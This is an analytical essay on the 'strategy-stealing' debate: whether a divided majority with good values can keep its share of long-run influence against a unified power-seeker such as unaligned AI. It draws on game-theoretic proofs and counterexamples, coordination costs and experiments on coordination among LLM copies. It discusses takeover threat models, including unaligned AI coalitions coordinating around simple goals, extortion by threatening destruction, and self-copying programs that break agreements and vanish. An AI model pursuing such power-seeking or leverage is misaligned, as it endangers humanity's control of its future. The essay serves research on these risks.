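# Many holders of good values against one unified power-seeker: the collective action problem

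## The argument that good values keep their share, and the objection from disunity

Artificial intelligence may eventually do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions, and researchers in AI safety have asked who would then hold influence over the long-run future. One version of the question assumes a fairly hopeful starting point, in which people and AI systems with decent aims own most of the world's resources. The rest belongs to a single actor, or a group acting as one, that seeks influence over the future and has no internal disagreement about its goals. The majority is far richer, but its members want different things, have to fund a common defence, and may fall out.

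The holders of good values face a collective action problem. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses that term for cases where every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none did, but their conflicting interests could leave them all worse off. Here, the holders would all gain from working together to keep their influence.

### The case for 99%

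Paul Christiano (2019) illustrates the hopeful position with an example in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give them, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. On the hopeful view, humans can then expect that, on average across possible futures, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving purposes they like.

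The argument that good values keep their share relies on symmetry. If an AI holds 1% of the resources, the humans holding the rest can be divided into 99 groups of 1% each, which makes a hundred equal players. If every human group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each player should expect 1% of the final influence, and the human groups together should expect 99%. Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which contains a proof for games where the players' shares always add up to one.

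The argument depends on a condition that Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gives them a similar amount of "flexible influence".

Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Savings, land and computing power are flexible, but a factory that can only make paperclips is not. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. A strategy that gained them a lot of something with only one use might gain them little of what they turn out to care about.

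The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. For certain symmetrical games, a proof shows that the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Christiano explained to a commenter that an AI system working for humans would find its strategy by whatever procedure its rival used, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate it.

He takes the assumption seriously because he thinks that, short of causing extinction, people can mainly change the relative weight of different preferences. The long-term outcome depends on that weight and on which outcomes are possible. Present decisions hardly change what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars. Colonising space sooner would bring in more resources, but decisions today shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Much of the weight of preferences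 comes from owning things, and here copying looks easy, because an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account.

A majority can copy a minority's strategies more easily than a minority can copy a majority's. For example, a person can choose to work mainly with others who share their values, but someone with rarer values gains less from the same policy. Christiano was less sure that strategies can be copied in politics. He imagined a parliament with obscure rules, where clever manoeuvres favour one set of values and supporters of other values have no equivalent move. Those supporters might have to set up a different parliament, which would require them to act as a group, and he doubted whether even that would always work.

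Christiano proposed to treat the assumption as a plausible default, look for ways it could fail, and drop it if he found enough of them. He conceded that there is no clean argument for it and did not claim that it is strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, the most important being the failure to align AI. Two of the others concern dealings between agents. An agent can bargain by threatening to destroy something valuable, or even humanity, and it is hard to predict what the agent would gain. Agents also find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the eleven in a comment on the essay, added a worry about things that benefit everyone, such as keeping the risk of extinction low. Smaller groups have less reason to contribute to these but benefit just as much when larger groups contribute, so they may end up with more than their share.

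Most of the 23 named readers who answered a poll on the essay's page were unconvinced. The poll asked for the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Four readers answered above 50%, and the median answer was 28%. These readers were self-selected, and the poll does not record their reasons, which could involve any of the eleven failures.

### A majority of many owners

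In Christiano's case, the 99% belongs to many owners with different aims, while the 1% may act as one. If resources were spread evenly over eight billion people, each of the 99 human groups would contain about eighty million people. The symmetry would hold only if those eighty million gathered influence as effectively as a single actor with no internal disagreements.

Christiano did touch on the point. He expected groups with diverse preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because an inefficient outcome is one that some change would improve for everybody, and he flagged bargaining failures as the reason this might not happen. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, answered in the comments that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it could well be hard. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought humans would probably keep their 99% if they had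 solved alignment, held 99% to begin with and "aren't infighting amongst each other". A good deal rests on that last proviso. (Shah also wondered how the world would get into such a position at all, since where people deploy AI without solving alignment he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.)

The first problem with having many owners is that defence against a power-seeker would be much like a public good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not that member contributed to it. If some households in a street hire a night patrol, burglars stay away from the other houses too. Similarly, an owner who contributed nothing to the defence would still be safer for it.

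Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. In David Hume's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two neighbours who own a wet meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each can see that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand owners will hardly manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. According to the encyclopedia, the incentive to free-ride arises when what a member gets depends mainly on how much the others contribute, when the member would probably lose more by contributing than they would gain from their own contribution, and when their choice has little effect on what the others do. A member is then better off not contributing, whether or not the others do. The group may fail to produce the good at all if everyone reasons this way, and produces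 it inefficiently if only some do.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to doubt that people with good values would each contribute to what they all value. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the reduction of existential risk. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each cares a thousand times more about the simulations. If a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1 to each person, a galaxy of the shared good is worth a thousandth, and a million such galaxies are worth 1,000. Everyone would therefore be a thousand times better off if all of them switched to the shared good. But a person who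 switches alone gives up 1 and gains a thousandth, so each prefers that the others switch, and left to themselves they produce none of the shared good.

The example assumes that people value each additional galaxy as much as the last, and Forethought says it is unsure whether future preferences will be like that. But the incentive requires only that people care somewhat about a common cause and more about their own projects, as most decent people do.

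A contest is a model of conflict in which each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, rises with its spending relative to the other side's. In the simplest version, a side that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the two parties to a lawsuit each spend 10,000 dollars on lawyers, their chances are even. If both raise their spending to 50,000 dollars, their chances are still even, but together they have spent another 80,000 dollars. Because the chances depend on relative spending, a rich side that spends little can lose to a poorer side that spends everything it has.

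### What "good values" means

The argument doesn't require settling which values are good. In a July 2025 talk titled "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith declined to define goodness and insisted only that it is a different concept from power. He mentioned consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good as the sort of thing people fear losing. Here, holders of good values are agents whose aims are decent in some such sense but differ from one another. One may care most about freedom and another about happiness. Each wants influence as a means to something else, while the power-seeker may want it only for its own sake.

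The holders of good values can be human or AI. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard for the children, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parent values. AI systems could similarly do all the competitive work on behalf of human aims. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will not stay competitive with AI in the long run, but that human values might.

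He also assumes that a good long-term future needs at least some powerful agents who are trying to bring good things about, though he admits that this is not obvious. If the assumption is false, the division of influence would matter less. Wei Dai noticed a related confusion in the discussion of Christiano's essay. People use "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the claim that humans can keep their share of influence and for the stronger claim that things will turn out acceptably if they do. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a majority could keep all of its influence and use it badly.

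### Wasted resources and shifted influence

Carlsmith complains that people conflate two harms of competition. Competition can waste resources, leaving every competitor worse off than under some available alternative, which he calls a negative-sum dynamic. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, but each builds because the other does. In a race to colonise the universe, every party might likewise burn resources for speed when all of them would prefer to go slower. Competition can also shift influence from good values to other values, even if nobody wastes anything, which is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. This may happen because the power-seeker is willing to lie, cheat and steal where its opponents are not, or because the opponents have frail biological humans to protect.

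The distinction matters because the remedies differ. No party wants an arms race, so each has a reason to sign a credible agreement that ends it, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. An agreement helps much less against a rival whose advantage comes from its values. His extreme case is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume, so it doesn't want to stop the waste. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. When a questioner pressed him, he also granted that he gets to choose the opponent. Some conceivable value system will have an advantage over almost any other, so the assumption is only worth testing against a rival we have reason to expect.

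With three or more parties, the two harms are harder to separate, because waste within the majority also shifts influence to the power-seeker. Suppose the majority holds 60 units of resources and the power-seeker 40, and the majority's members waste 20 units on an arms race among themselves. All of them would prefer to avoid this waste, but the power-seeker, which took no part, now holds half of what is left. The effect is much smaller if the majority starts with a much larger share. If it held 99 units to the power-seeker's 1 and wasted a third of them, it would still hold about 98.5% of what is left.

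Wei Dai makes a related point with a two-player game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Player A moves first, then player B, and each may press a button, pass, or surrender. Pressing gives the presser a 60% chance of winning, and the payoffs imply that the remaining 40% is a disaster worth nothing to either player. If both pass, each wins half the time. Winning is worth 3 to either player, but losing to the other player is worth 2 to A and nothing to B. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can foresee this. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering 2, so A surrenders, although B had no move that A lacked. B wins because both players want to avoid the disaster and B minds losing more. This cannot happen in a game where the shares always add up to one, and Wei Dai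 argues that technological races are not such games.

The result depends on how much A values B's victory. If A valued it at less than 1.8, A would press too. Someone facing a power-seeker that shares none of their aims might value its victory at close to zero, so the example fits rivalry between two decent parties better than it fits a decent party against the power-seeker.

Disunity might reduce the majority's influence in three ways. Members may free-ride on the common defence. They may spend time and resources bargaining over who pays for it, or fail to agree. They may also fight one another. There are three proposed remedies. AI systems could write and enforce contracts that bind members to contribute. Members could merge into one agent that pursues an agreed compromise of their goals. Or they could give institutions they trust the power to compel payment, as governments do with taxes.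 Forethought initially had high hopes for voluntary contracts among parties with very advanced AI, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to escape even then.

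## What symmetry guarantees a divided majority

Christiano took his argument for 99% from a proof by Jessica Taylor about a deliberately simple game. There are *n* players. Each submits one action from a list that is the same for everybody, and the rules then divide a prize among them. No share can be negative and the shares always add up to one, so Taylor calls it a unit-sum game. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know, which she writes as *X*. (In her earlier posts it was the colour of the sun.)

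The game is symmetric if its rules are the same for every player, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. If each player stands for an equal amount of the world's resources, a group that owns 60% of the resources is a coalition of 60% of the players. A coalition adopts a policy, which assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members might take. A policy can make the members' choices depend on each other. For example, ten members might agree to all take the same action, chosen by a private roll of the dice.

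Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, is about coalitions with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than one. Given the policies of everyone outside it, such a coalition has a policy that brings it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, whatever *X* turns out to be. For example, a coalition of half the players can secure half the prize (*k* = 2), three quarters can secure three quarters (*k* = 4), and 99% can secure 99% (*k* = 100).

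A game with a thousand players, ten in the rival coalition and 990 in the majority, illustrates the proof. (If there are several rivals, Taylor lumps them together.) The majority is split into 99 blocks of ten, the same size as the rival. Each block draws its ten actions from the same probabilities that the rival uses, independently of the other blocks. There are then a hundred groups of ten, all behaving in statistically the same way. Since the rules don't depend on who the players are, all hundred groups have the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each group's expected share is 1%, and the majority's 99 blocks together have an expected share of 99%.

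If the numbers don't divide evenly, some majority players belong to no block, and the proof holds whatever they do. The rival and the *k* − 1 blocks still have equal expected shares. These *k* shares can't add up to more than one, so the rival's expected share is at most 1/*k*.

None of the blocks has to know *X*. Suppose the rival has found out that the sun is yellow and that some action works especially well under a yellow sun. Its policy will then be to take that action, and a block that copies the policy benefits from the discovery without having made it. This interested Taylor, who concluded that if most powerful AI systems shared human values, they could, under some assumptions, win a large part of the universe without starting from good guesses about what it is like.

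The 99% is an average, though. If the winner takes everything, each of the hundred blocks has a 1% chance of winning. The majority can be 99% sure that one of its blocks will win, but its other 98 will then get nothing. The majority's expected share is still 99%, but the difference could matter a great deal to blocks with different values, many of which would prefer a certain 1% to a 1% chance of everything.

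### What each block has to be able to do

The blocks don't have to cooperate or even communicate with one another. They can have different goals and no common plan. Taylor wanted this because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it implausible to rely on a secret shared by the whole majority. In her proof, only members of the same block share a secret, and the ten members of a block should be able to keep one about as well as the rival's ten can.

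Within a block, however, the members must coordinate as closely as the rival's members do. Taylor's other theorem uses a game that shows how much this matters. Every player picks a number, those who picked the most popular number split the prize equally, and in a tie the lowest number wins. She used the game to prove that a majority acting as one can sometimes get nearly everything. Its members secretly agree on a random number, which outsiders can only guess. With 100 players and 100 numbers, a coalition of 51 can expect over 99% of the prize. The result also means that no strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game.

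A majority that can't coordinate does badly in the same game. Suppose a thousand players choose among a million numbers, and the ten rivals agree on one. If the other 990 each choose at random, hardly any two of them pick the same number. The rivals' number is then the most popular, with ten votes, and 1% of the players win practically the whole prize. If the 990 instead form 99 blocks of ten, and each block agrees on its own number, a hundred groups tie and each has a 1% chance of holding the lowest number. The majority is back at 99%, even though its blocks haven't coordinated with each other.

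This is an extreme case, because the game rewards only coordination. If the players were a thousand savers who each put money into the same fund, scattered savers would do as well as coordinated ones. Real struggles for influence fall between these two cases, depending on how much acting at scale helps. Christiano's blocks of eighty million people might find it hard to act at scale.

A block must also know the rival's policy. Taylor takes that policy as given and constructs the majority's answer to it, so the answer changes with the policy. The block doesn't need to know the rival's actual move. In the number game, it only needs to know that the rival's members agree on a random number, not which number. Christiano suggests that an aligned AI would search for strategies by the same procedure as its rival. That would help here, because a block that can work out the policy itself doesn't have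 to spy.

Taylor saw a further difficulty with copying, which she called major. All the players in her model choose from the same list of actions, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on a player's situation. A rival that owns a harbour might grow rich by charging tolls. A block in the middle of a desert can't copy that, and has to work out what an equally clever strategy would be there. Taylor therefore proposed interpreting the "actions" as ways of turning one's situation into a plan for gathering resources. She did not see how an observer could identify another agent's policy in that form, and left the question open.

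The theorem also concerns only the coalition's total. It shows that a good policy exists for the 990 players, but not that each player would want to carry out their part. That is doubtful if taking part is burdensome and members who don't take part still benefit.

### Two players who beat three

Subtracting 1/*n* from every player's share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, in which gains and losses cancel out. The theorem still allows a majority coalition to expect a loss in such a game. While thinking about Taylor's result, Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, found symmetric zero-sum games that a majority is bound to lose, even if its members see their opponents' moves before choosing their own. His first example was complicated, and a commenter called cousin_it suggested a simpler one.

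Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour win, and the others pay 1 each, which the winners split equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, no one pays. Two of the players form a pair, and the other three form a trio. One member of the pair chooses red and the other chooses blue.

If the whole trio chooses blue, there are four blues and one red. The blues pay 1 each and the red, who belongs to the pair, collects 4. The pair gains 4 and pays 1, so it finishes 3 ahead. The trio does better to split up. If two of its members choose blue and one chooses red, the three blues pay 1 each and the two reds collect 1.5 each. The trio gains 1.5 and pays 2, so it loses 0.5 to the pair. Swapping the colours changes nothing, so losing 0.5 is the best the trio can do.

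Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by five puts this in unit-sum form. The pair gets (2 + 0.5)/5, or half the prize. The trio, which is 60% of the players, gets (3 − 0.5)/5, which is also half.

The trio loses because one member has no partner. The other two can copy the pair, with one on red and one on blue, and do as well as the pair, gaining 0.5 between them. The third player loses 1 whichever colour they choose. Half of that loss goes to the rival pair and half to the other two members of the trio, which helps the third player only if those two share it. Armstrong noticed that they might prefer not to. If the trio splits its loss evenly, each member loses about 0.17, but if two of them abandon the third and split their own winnings, each gains 0.25.

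Armstrong generalised the game to a rival coalition of any size *m* by offering *m* colours. The rival's members each take a different colour. The majority can form *q* complete sets of *m* players who do the same, with *r* players left over. Each leftover player loses 1, and all the complete sets, including the rival, share the proceeds equally, so the rival gains *r*/(*q* + 1). In unit-sum form, its share is exactly 1/(*q* + 1), the most that Taylor's theorem allows, so no stronger guarantee holds for all symmetric unit-sum games.

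How much a majority could lose in this way depends on its size. A coalition with just under two thirds of the players can form only one block as big as its rival, so the theorem guarantees it no more than half the prize, and it could lose almost 17 percentage points. A coalition with just under 99% can form 97 or more such blocks and can lose only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so leftover players make almost no difference to the 99% in Christiano's example.

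Armstrong's games are also contrived. One commenter objected that the two-colour version puts coalitions with an odd number of members at a disadvantage, whether or not they are majorities. With seven players, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three. A single game is enough to show that the theorem can't be improved, but it isn't evidence that majorities usually lose ground like this.

Another limit on the theorem came up in the discussion, and it may matter more in practice. In cousin_it's first version of the game, the five people each pick a mate, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Any two people can pick each other and beat the remaining three. The game isn't symmetric by Taylor's definition, though it looks fair, because an action such as "pick player 2" singles out a particular player. Attacks, bribes and offers of alliance also target particular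 people, so her proof as it stands doesn't cover them.

### Games without a fixed total

The theorem depends heavily on the fixed total. In a unit-sum game, blocks that quarrel can only redistribute the prize. If players can destroy part of the prize, symmetry still gives equal results to groups that behave alike, but those results may be equally bad. And if players care about each other's shares, a strategy that suits one may not suit another.

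Wei Dai's 2026 button game is an example of this. A surrenders for a payoff of 2 because pressing would be worth only 1.8 and passing 1.2. The two players' payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins, and 0 if both lose. A's surrender leaves neither player at risk and produces the largest total the game allows, but it also gives B the whole victory.

If B also valued losing to the other player at 2, as A does, pressing would be worth 1.8 to B and passing 2.5, so B would pass. A could foresee that and pass as well, and each would win half the time.

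For A to give way, the button's chance of success, 60% here, also has to be between 50% and two thirds. Within that range, B's readiness to press is believable. If the chance were below 50%, B would do better to pass, so A would have nothing to fear. If it were above two thirds, pressing would be worth more than 2 to A, who would press first. The range widens as A values B's victory more. If A valued it at 2.7 instead of 2, A would surrender to any button with a chance of success between 50% and 90%.

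Dai concluded that strategy-stealing fails even for consequentialists, agents who judge actions only by their results, and he was puzzled that the idea is so influential among people in AI safety. One reader agreed and complained that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, although it was originally stated tentatively.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had mentioned as an example, defended a narrower claim. He thought that if people had more or less completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for those mainly concerned with the long-run future, because they care mostly about long-run resources and a galaxy held by one party isn't available to another. He accepted that strategy-stealing fails without alignment, and that other things can go wrong for anyone who isn't trying to maximise long-run resources. He also accepted that copying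 a ruthless rival might require very unpleasant measures, such as living in a bunker for protection against biological attack and limiting one's exposure to ideas.

He also allowed a few exceptions, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If someone could set it off deliberately, an agent with tiny resources might destroy everything unless others policed all of space. Elsewhere Greenblatt has worried about a race to launch space probes, which could disadvantage people who want to stop and think.

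Dai offered three reasons to doubt that long-run resources are a fixed sum. Colonising space might resemble a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone uses up a shared resource because the others will if they don't, an impression he got from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Wars might destroy a large part of the resources. And value might grow faster than the resources someone holds, an idea he connected with the physics of black holes. If value grew with the square of the mass someone held, two halves of a galaxy in separate hands would together be worth half as much as the whole galaxy in one.

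Greenblatt thought a destructive race for space was possible but unlikely, partly because the parties could easily negotiate to avoid it. He also didn't expect many of them to have locust-like values. Dai answered that easy negotiation doesn't make the total fixed again. If everyone negotiates to avoid ruin, the threat of ruin still shapes the deal, and a party that can make that threat credibly will get better terms than one that can't. In his button game, the more cautious player does worse even though the outcome is perfectly efficient.

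I think Dai has the better of this particular point.

 The theorem needs a fixed total, and a deal struck to avoid a disaster is not the same thing.

Greenblatt also doubted that burning more resources would win anyone a larger part of the universe, since a tiny fraction of one's resources might be enough to send out enormous numbers of probes at nearly the speed of light. He said he wasn't very confident of this and hadn't looked into it seriously. Dai countered with a language model's answer that the energy needed to speed up a probe rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, and that a probe must also carry fuel to slow down.

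Another commenter found this too vague, because at such speeds even a large amount of extra energy adds very little speed. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light has about three and a half times the kinetic energy of an equally heavy one at 99%, and over a million light years it arrives about 9,000 years sooner. That saving is trivial on a journey of a million years, but it could be decisive if whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy.

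Dai conceded that his answer had not been conclusive and made a different argument. A party could spend its resources on more colony ships, or on warships to escort them, instead of on speed. He modeled what might follow with two players who each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2 by using up what they own. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A keeps 0.5 − *a* of Galaxy 1 and wins *a*/(*a* + *b*) of Galaxy 2. A should keep spending until one more unit wins only one more unit, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The same holds for B, so they spend equally, and the equation gives 0.25 each. Each player uses up half of what it had, wins half of Galaxy 2, and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to divide Galaxy 2 equally, each would have finished with 1.

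Both players in this model waste resources, and neither gains on the other. That changes if they start out unequal. Suppose a majority acting as one owns 99% of Galaxy 1, and a rival owns 1% and spends all of it on the race. By the same reasoning, the majority's best reply is to spend 0.09. It then wins 90% of Galaxy 2 and keeps 0.90 of Galaxy 1, for a total of 1.80, while the rival finishes with 0.10. The rival's share of what is left has risen from 1% to about 5%.

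The majority could hold its rival to 1% by copying the rival's strategy. It would then spend everything it owns, win 99% of Galaxy 2, and have nothing left of Galaxy 1, for a total of 0.99 galaxies instead of 1.80. A majority that wants resources for some purpose would rather accept a slightly smaller share and keep the larger total. Both totals are well below 1.98, which is 99% of the two original galaxies.

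The model assumes that using more resources always wins more, no matter how much the players have already used, which Greenblatt disputed. If a small amount were enough to reach everything within range, the players would have no reason to use up half a galaxy. Nobody in the discussion settled which view is closer to the truth.

Lukas Finnveden, who had sorted Christiano's list of failures years before, defended the idea on different grounds. He argued that some situations are close to zero-sum, and that where they aren't, it helps to keep track of why not and what difference it makes. In his experience, people who bring up strategy-stealing want to hear specific reasons why it would fail in a given case, and how serious those reasons are, rather than taking it for granted. He also thought Dai's game covered only a small part of the subject, since by his count only two of the eleven failures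 on Christiano's list arise because a situation isn't zero-sum.

Being divided can hurt a majority whether or not the total is fixed. In the number-picking game, no one can destroy any of the prize, but 990 players who choose separately still lose nearly all of it to ten who coordinate.

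## What unity gains and what it costs

Outside the number-picking game, how much a majority loses by being divided depends on how much more a large coordinated group can do with each unit of resources than a small one can.

### Why companies stop growing

A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it makes more. A company that spends 100 million dollars designing a chip spends the same whether it sells a thousand chips or a million, so the biggest seller has the lowest cost per chip. Some products also improve with size, such as a messaging service, which becomes more useful with every person who joins.

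Merging can help as well, because parts of one company don't need to profit from each other. Suppose one firm makes all the batteries and another makes all the electric cars. At a price of *p*, buyers want 12 − *p* cars, and production costs are negligible. The battery maker earns most by charging 6 per battery. The car maker then earns most by charging 9 per car, so it sells three cars and the two firms earn 27 in total. A merged firm would charge 6 per car, sell six cars and earn 36, a third more.

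Despite these advantages, no single company ends up owning everything. Wei Dai explained why in a 2019 essay, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or obstruct each other, and a hundred form 4,950. At some size the extra coordination costs cancel out the extra efficiency, and the company stops growing.

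Dai meant the problems that arise because people want different things. Employees care about their own careers, so the company has to monitor them. They hide bad news from their managers and put effort into looking productive. Departments get stuck in arrangements that suit nobody but none can change alone. If all the workers were AI systems that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these problems would disappear, and the company could grow much bigger. Looking only at output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy.

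The argument requires only that many copies of an AI serve the same principal, meaning the person or group they work for. The AI systems don't need explicit goals, and different systems don't need to merge their goals. Dai thought some countries might anticipate this, nationalise everything productive and put it under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or to a small, close-knit group. They could then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

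However, the savings he describes arise within a single owner's holdings. If everyone has access to equally good AI, each member of the majority can run their own property just as smoothly as the power-seeker. The power-seeker still has the advantage of size, since an owner with a hundredth of its resources can't spread the cost of designing a chip as widely. Buying the same AI as one's neighbours doesn't remove this disadvantage, because copies that work for different owners still have to bargain on their owners' behalf.

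### Goals that are easy to state

The ninth failure on Christiano's list, "short-term unity and coordination", concerns power-seekers who start out separate. Christiano thought AI systems more likely than humans to have long-term goals that are easy to state and reason about. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they can agree on a project that will produce a certain number of each. Humans who don't yet know what they want can't specify the output this way, so they have to agree on who will control whatever the project produces, which is harder. Unaligned AI systems with 1% of the world's resources might therefore form one efficient coalition, while humans with the other 99% fail to form 99 coalitions to match it.

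Finnveden's *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* groups together cases where flexible influence is intrinsically easier to gather when pursuing some goals than others. Christiano's ninth failure fits in this group.

Christiano thought two things limit the damage. One is how much a large coalition gains from its size. If it gets only 5% more out of its resources than a small one, it can't pull far ahead. This is less reassuring if the gain compounds instead of coming once. Suppose a coalition with 1% of the world's resources grows by 5% a year while everyone else grows by 4%. It would hold about 2.6% after a century and, if growth could last that long, more than half after five centuries.

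The other limit is how good the arrangements are for people who want flexible influence but can't agree on what to use it for. They could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the pool, with time to become wiser and strike bargains about its use before anyone knew who had won. They could also divide what a joint project produces and decide later what to do with it, or keep a vote that can overrule certain uses. Christiano thought these solutions were good enough that he didn't expect a big problem. But he admitted that many of them work much better when people have similar preferences, or at least some trust that the others will behave decently, and a majority whose members differ a great deal can't count on either.

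### When influence grows faster than size

A simple calculation shows how much the returns to size matter. Suppose a power-seeker holds 30% of the world's resources, and each group's influence is proportional to the square of its size. This would be roughly true if influence came from connections between members, because doubling a group's size gives it about four times as many pairs of members.

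If the other 70% belongs to seventy separate holders with 1% each, the power-seeker's influence is 30² = 900, and theirs adds up to 70 × 1² = 70. The power-seeker gets 900/970, or about 93%. Other ways of organising the same 70% give very different results:

| How the majority is organised | Rival's share, influence proportional to size | Rival's share, influence proportional to size squared |
|---|---|---|
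| Seventy holders of 1% | 30% | 93% |
| One bloc of 35% and thirty-five holders of 1% | 30% | 42% |
| Two blocs of 35% | 30% | 27% |
| One bloc of 70% | 30% | 16% |

When influence is proportional to size, the majority loses no influence by being divided. When a larger group gets more influence per unit of resources, a rival that is bigger than every group in the majority always ends up with a larger share of influence than of resources. The majority doesn't have to unite completely to prevent this. Two blocs that dislike each other can keep the rival's influence below 30%, provided each is larger than the rival and they don't fight.

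A single large bloc may not be enough, though. In the table's second row, the 35% bloc is bigger than the rival, but the rival still gains because half of the majority's resources lie outside the bloc. The thirty-five separate holders do worst, with 35% of the resources but less than 2% of the influence. Most of what they lose goes to the decent bloc.

The same rule can favour a much smaller rival. Christiano's power-seeker with 1% gets 1% of the influence if it faces 99 groups of its own size, as Taylor's theorem would suggest. The power-seeker gets half of the influence if the majority instead consists of 9,900 holders with 0.01% each.

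Squaring is a steep rule, and a gentler one would give the power-seeker less of an advantage. If doubling a group's size multiplied its influence by about 2.14 instead of 4 (an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2), the power-seeker with 30% would get 38% against seventy separate holders. It is an open question how steep the returns are in practice. They probably vary a lot between activities, since a search engine gains far more from being huge than a restaurant does.

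### How united a power-seeker would be

The example treats the rival as one actor, which is a strong assumption about any human organisation. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will report honestly, and these people have ambitions of their own. The conquistadors' ambitions set them against each other. In 1520, while Hernán Cortés was conquering Mexico, the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest him. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's faction executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and Almagro's supporters later assassinated Pizarro.

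The Spanish still conquered both countries. A power-seeker can win without being fully united if its opponents are more divided or its other advantages are large enough.

A ruler with an army and a civil service of AI copies would no longer depend on ambitious subordinates, provided the ruler could make the copies loyal. If nobody has solved alignment, the copies would have their own aims, just as human subordinates do.

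If the AI is itself the power-seeker, its copies need a common goal, and copying alone doesn't ensure that. If an AI wants the world to contain more paperclips, its copies all want the same thing. But if it wants to complete its own task or please its own user, copies with different tasks or users may want different things.

Copies of an AI can also become different from one another. In *AGIs as collectives*, AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses groups of generally intelligent AI systems that work together much as people do. The members may start out identical, because anyone who builds a useful AI has good reason to run many copies of it. But training then changes each member separately, and they cooperate only because their individual incentives favor it.

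Ngo thought such a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI capable of the same intellectual work, because its members' goals might conflict, though he was not sure. But competition among the members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. One of his commenters added that two AI systems can be alike to different degrees. They can be bit-for-bit identical, share a neural network but have different memories, or have networks that descend from a common ancestor.

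Members who do disagree may find it hard to hold each other to agreements. A person who breaks a contract has a body, which makes it difficult to hide from the government, but a program that can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world could break a promise and disappear. One AI also may not be able to check what another wants, since a system's goals may be contained in its neural network and not written down anywhere. This is a serious problem for proposals to merge the goals of different AI systems, but less of a problem for Dai's argument about scale, which only requires that the copies do what one principal asks.

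### Experiments with copies

Recent experiments offer some evidence that similar AI systems coordinate better than dissimilar ones. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies tacit coordination, or matching someone else's choice without communicating, as when two people separated in a city both guess where to meet. In each task, models did better when they came from the same family, such as successive versions of Llama. Humans did better than the models in one of the tasks.

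*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation over longer periods in a survival game where teams of three agents explore, make tools, trade and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at the same time, and others require one agent to finish what another has just started. The researchers scored these joint jobs separately from ordinary progress.

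They compared six mixed teams, each made up of three different models, with teams made up of three copies of one of those models. All six mixed teams coordinated worse. On the hardest setting, the teams of copies earned on average about 9.6% of the available reward for joint jobs, and the mixed teams earned 3.3 percentage points less, a loss of about a third. The mixed teams did 1.1 points better at ordinary progress.

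The mixed teams played the same game for the same rewards, so conflicting values probably don't explain the gap. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have different habits of communicating and planning. If so, a majority that uses many kinds of AI could coordinate worse than a rival that uses one kind, even when its members agree on what to do. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one game and six teams, two of which used the same three models in different roles, and the researchers call it initial.

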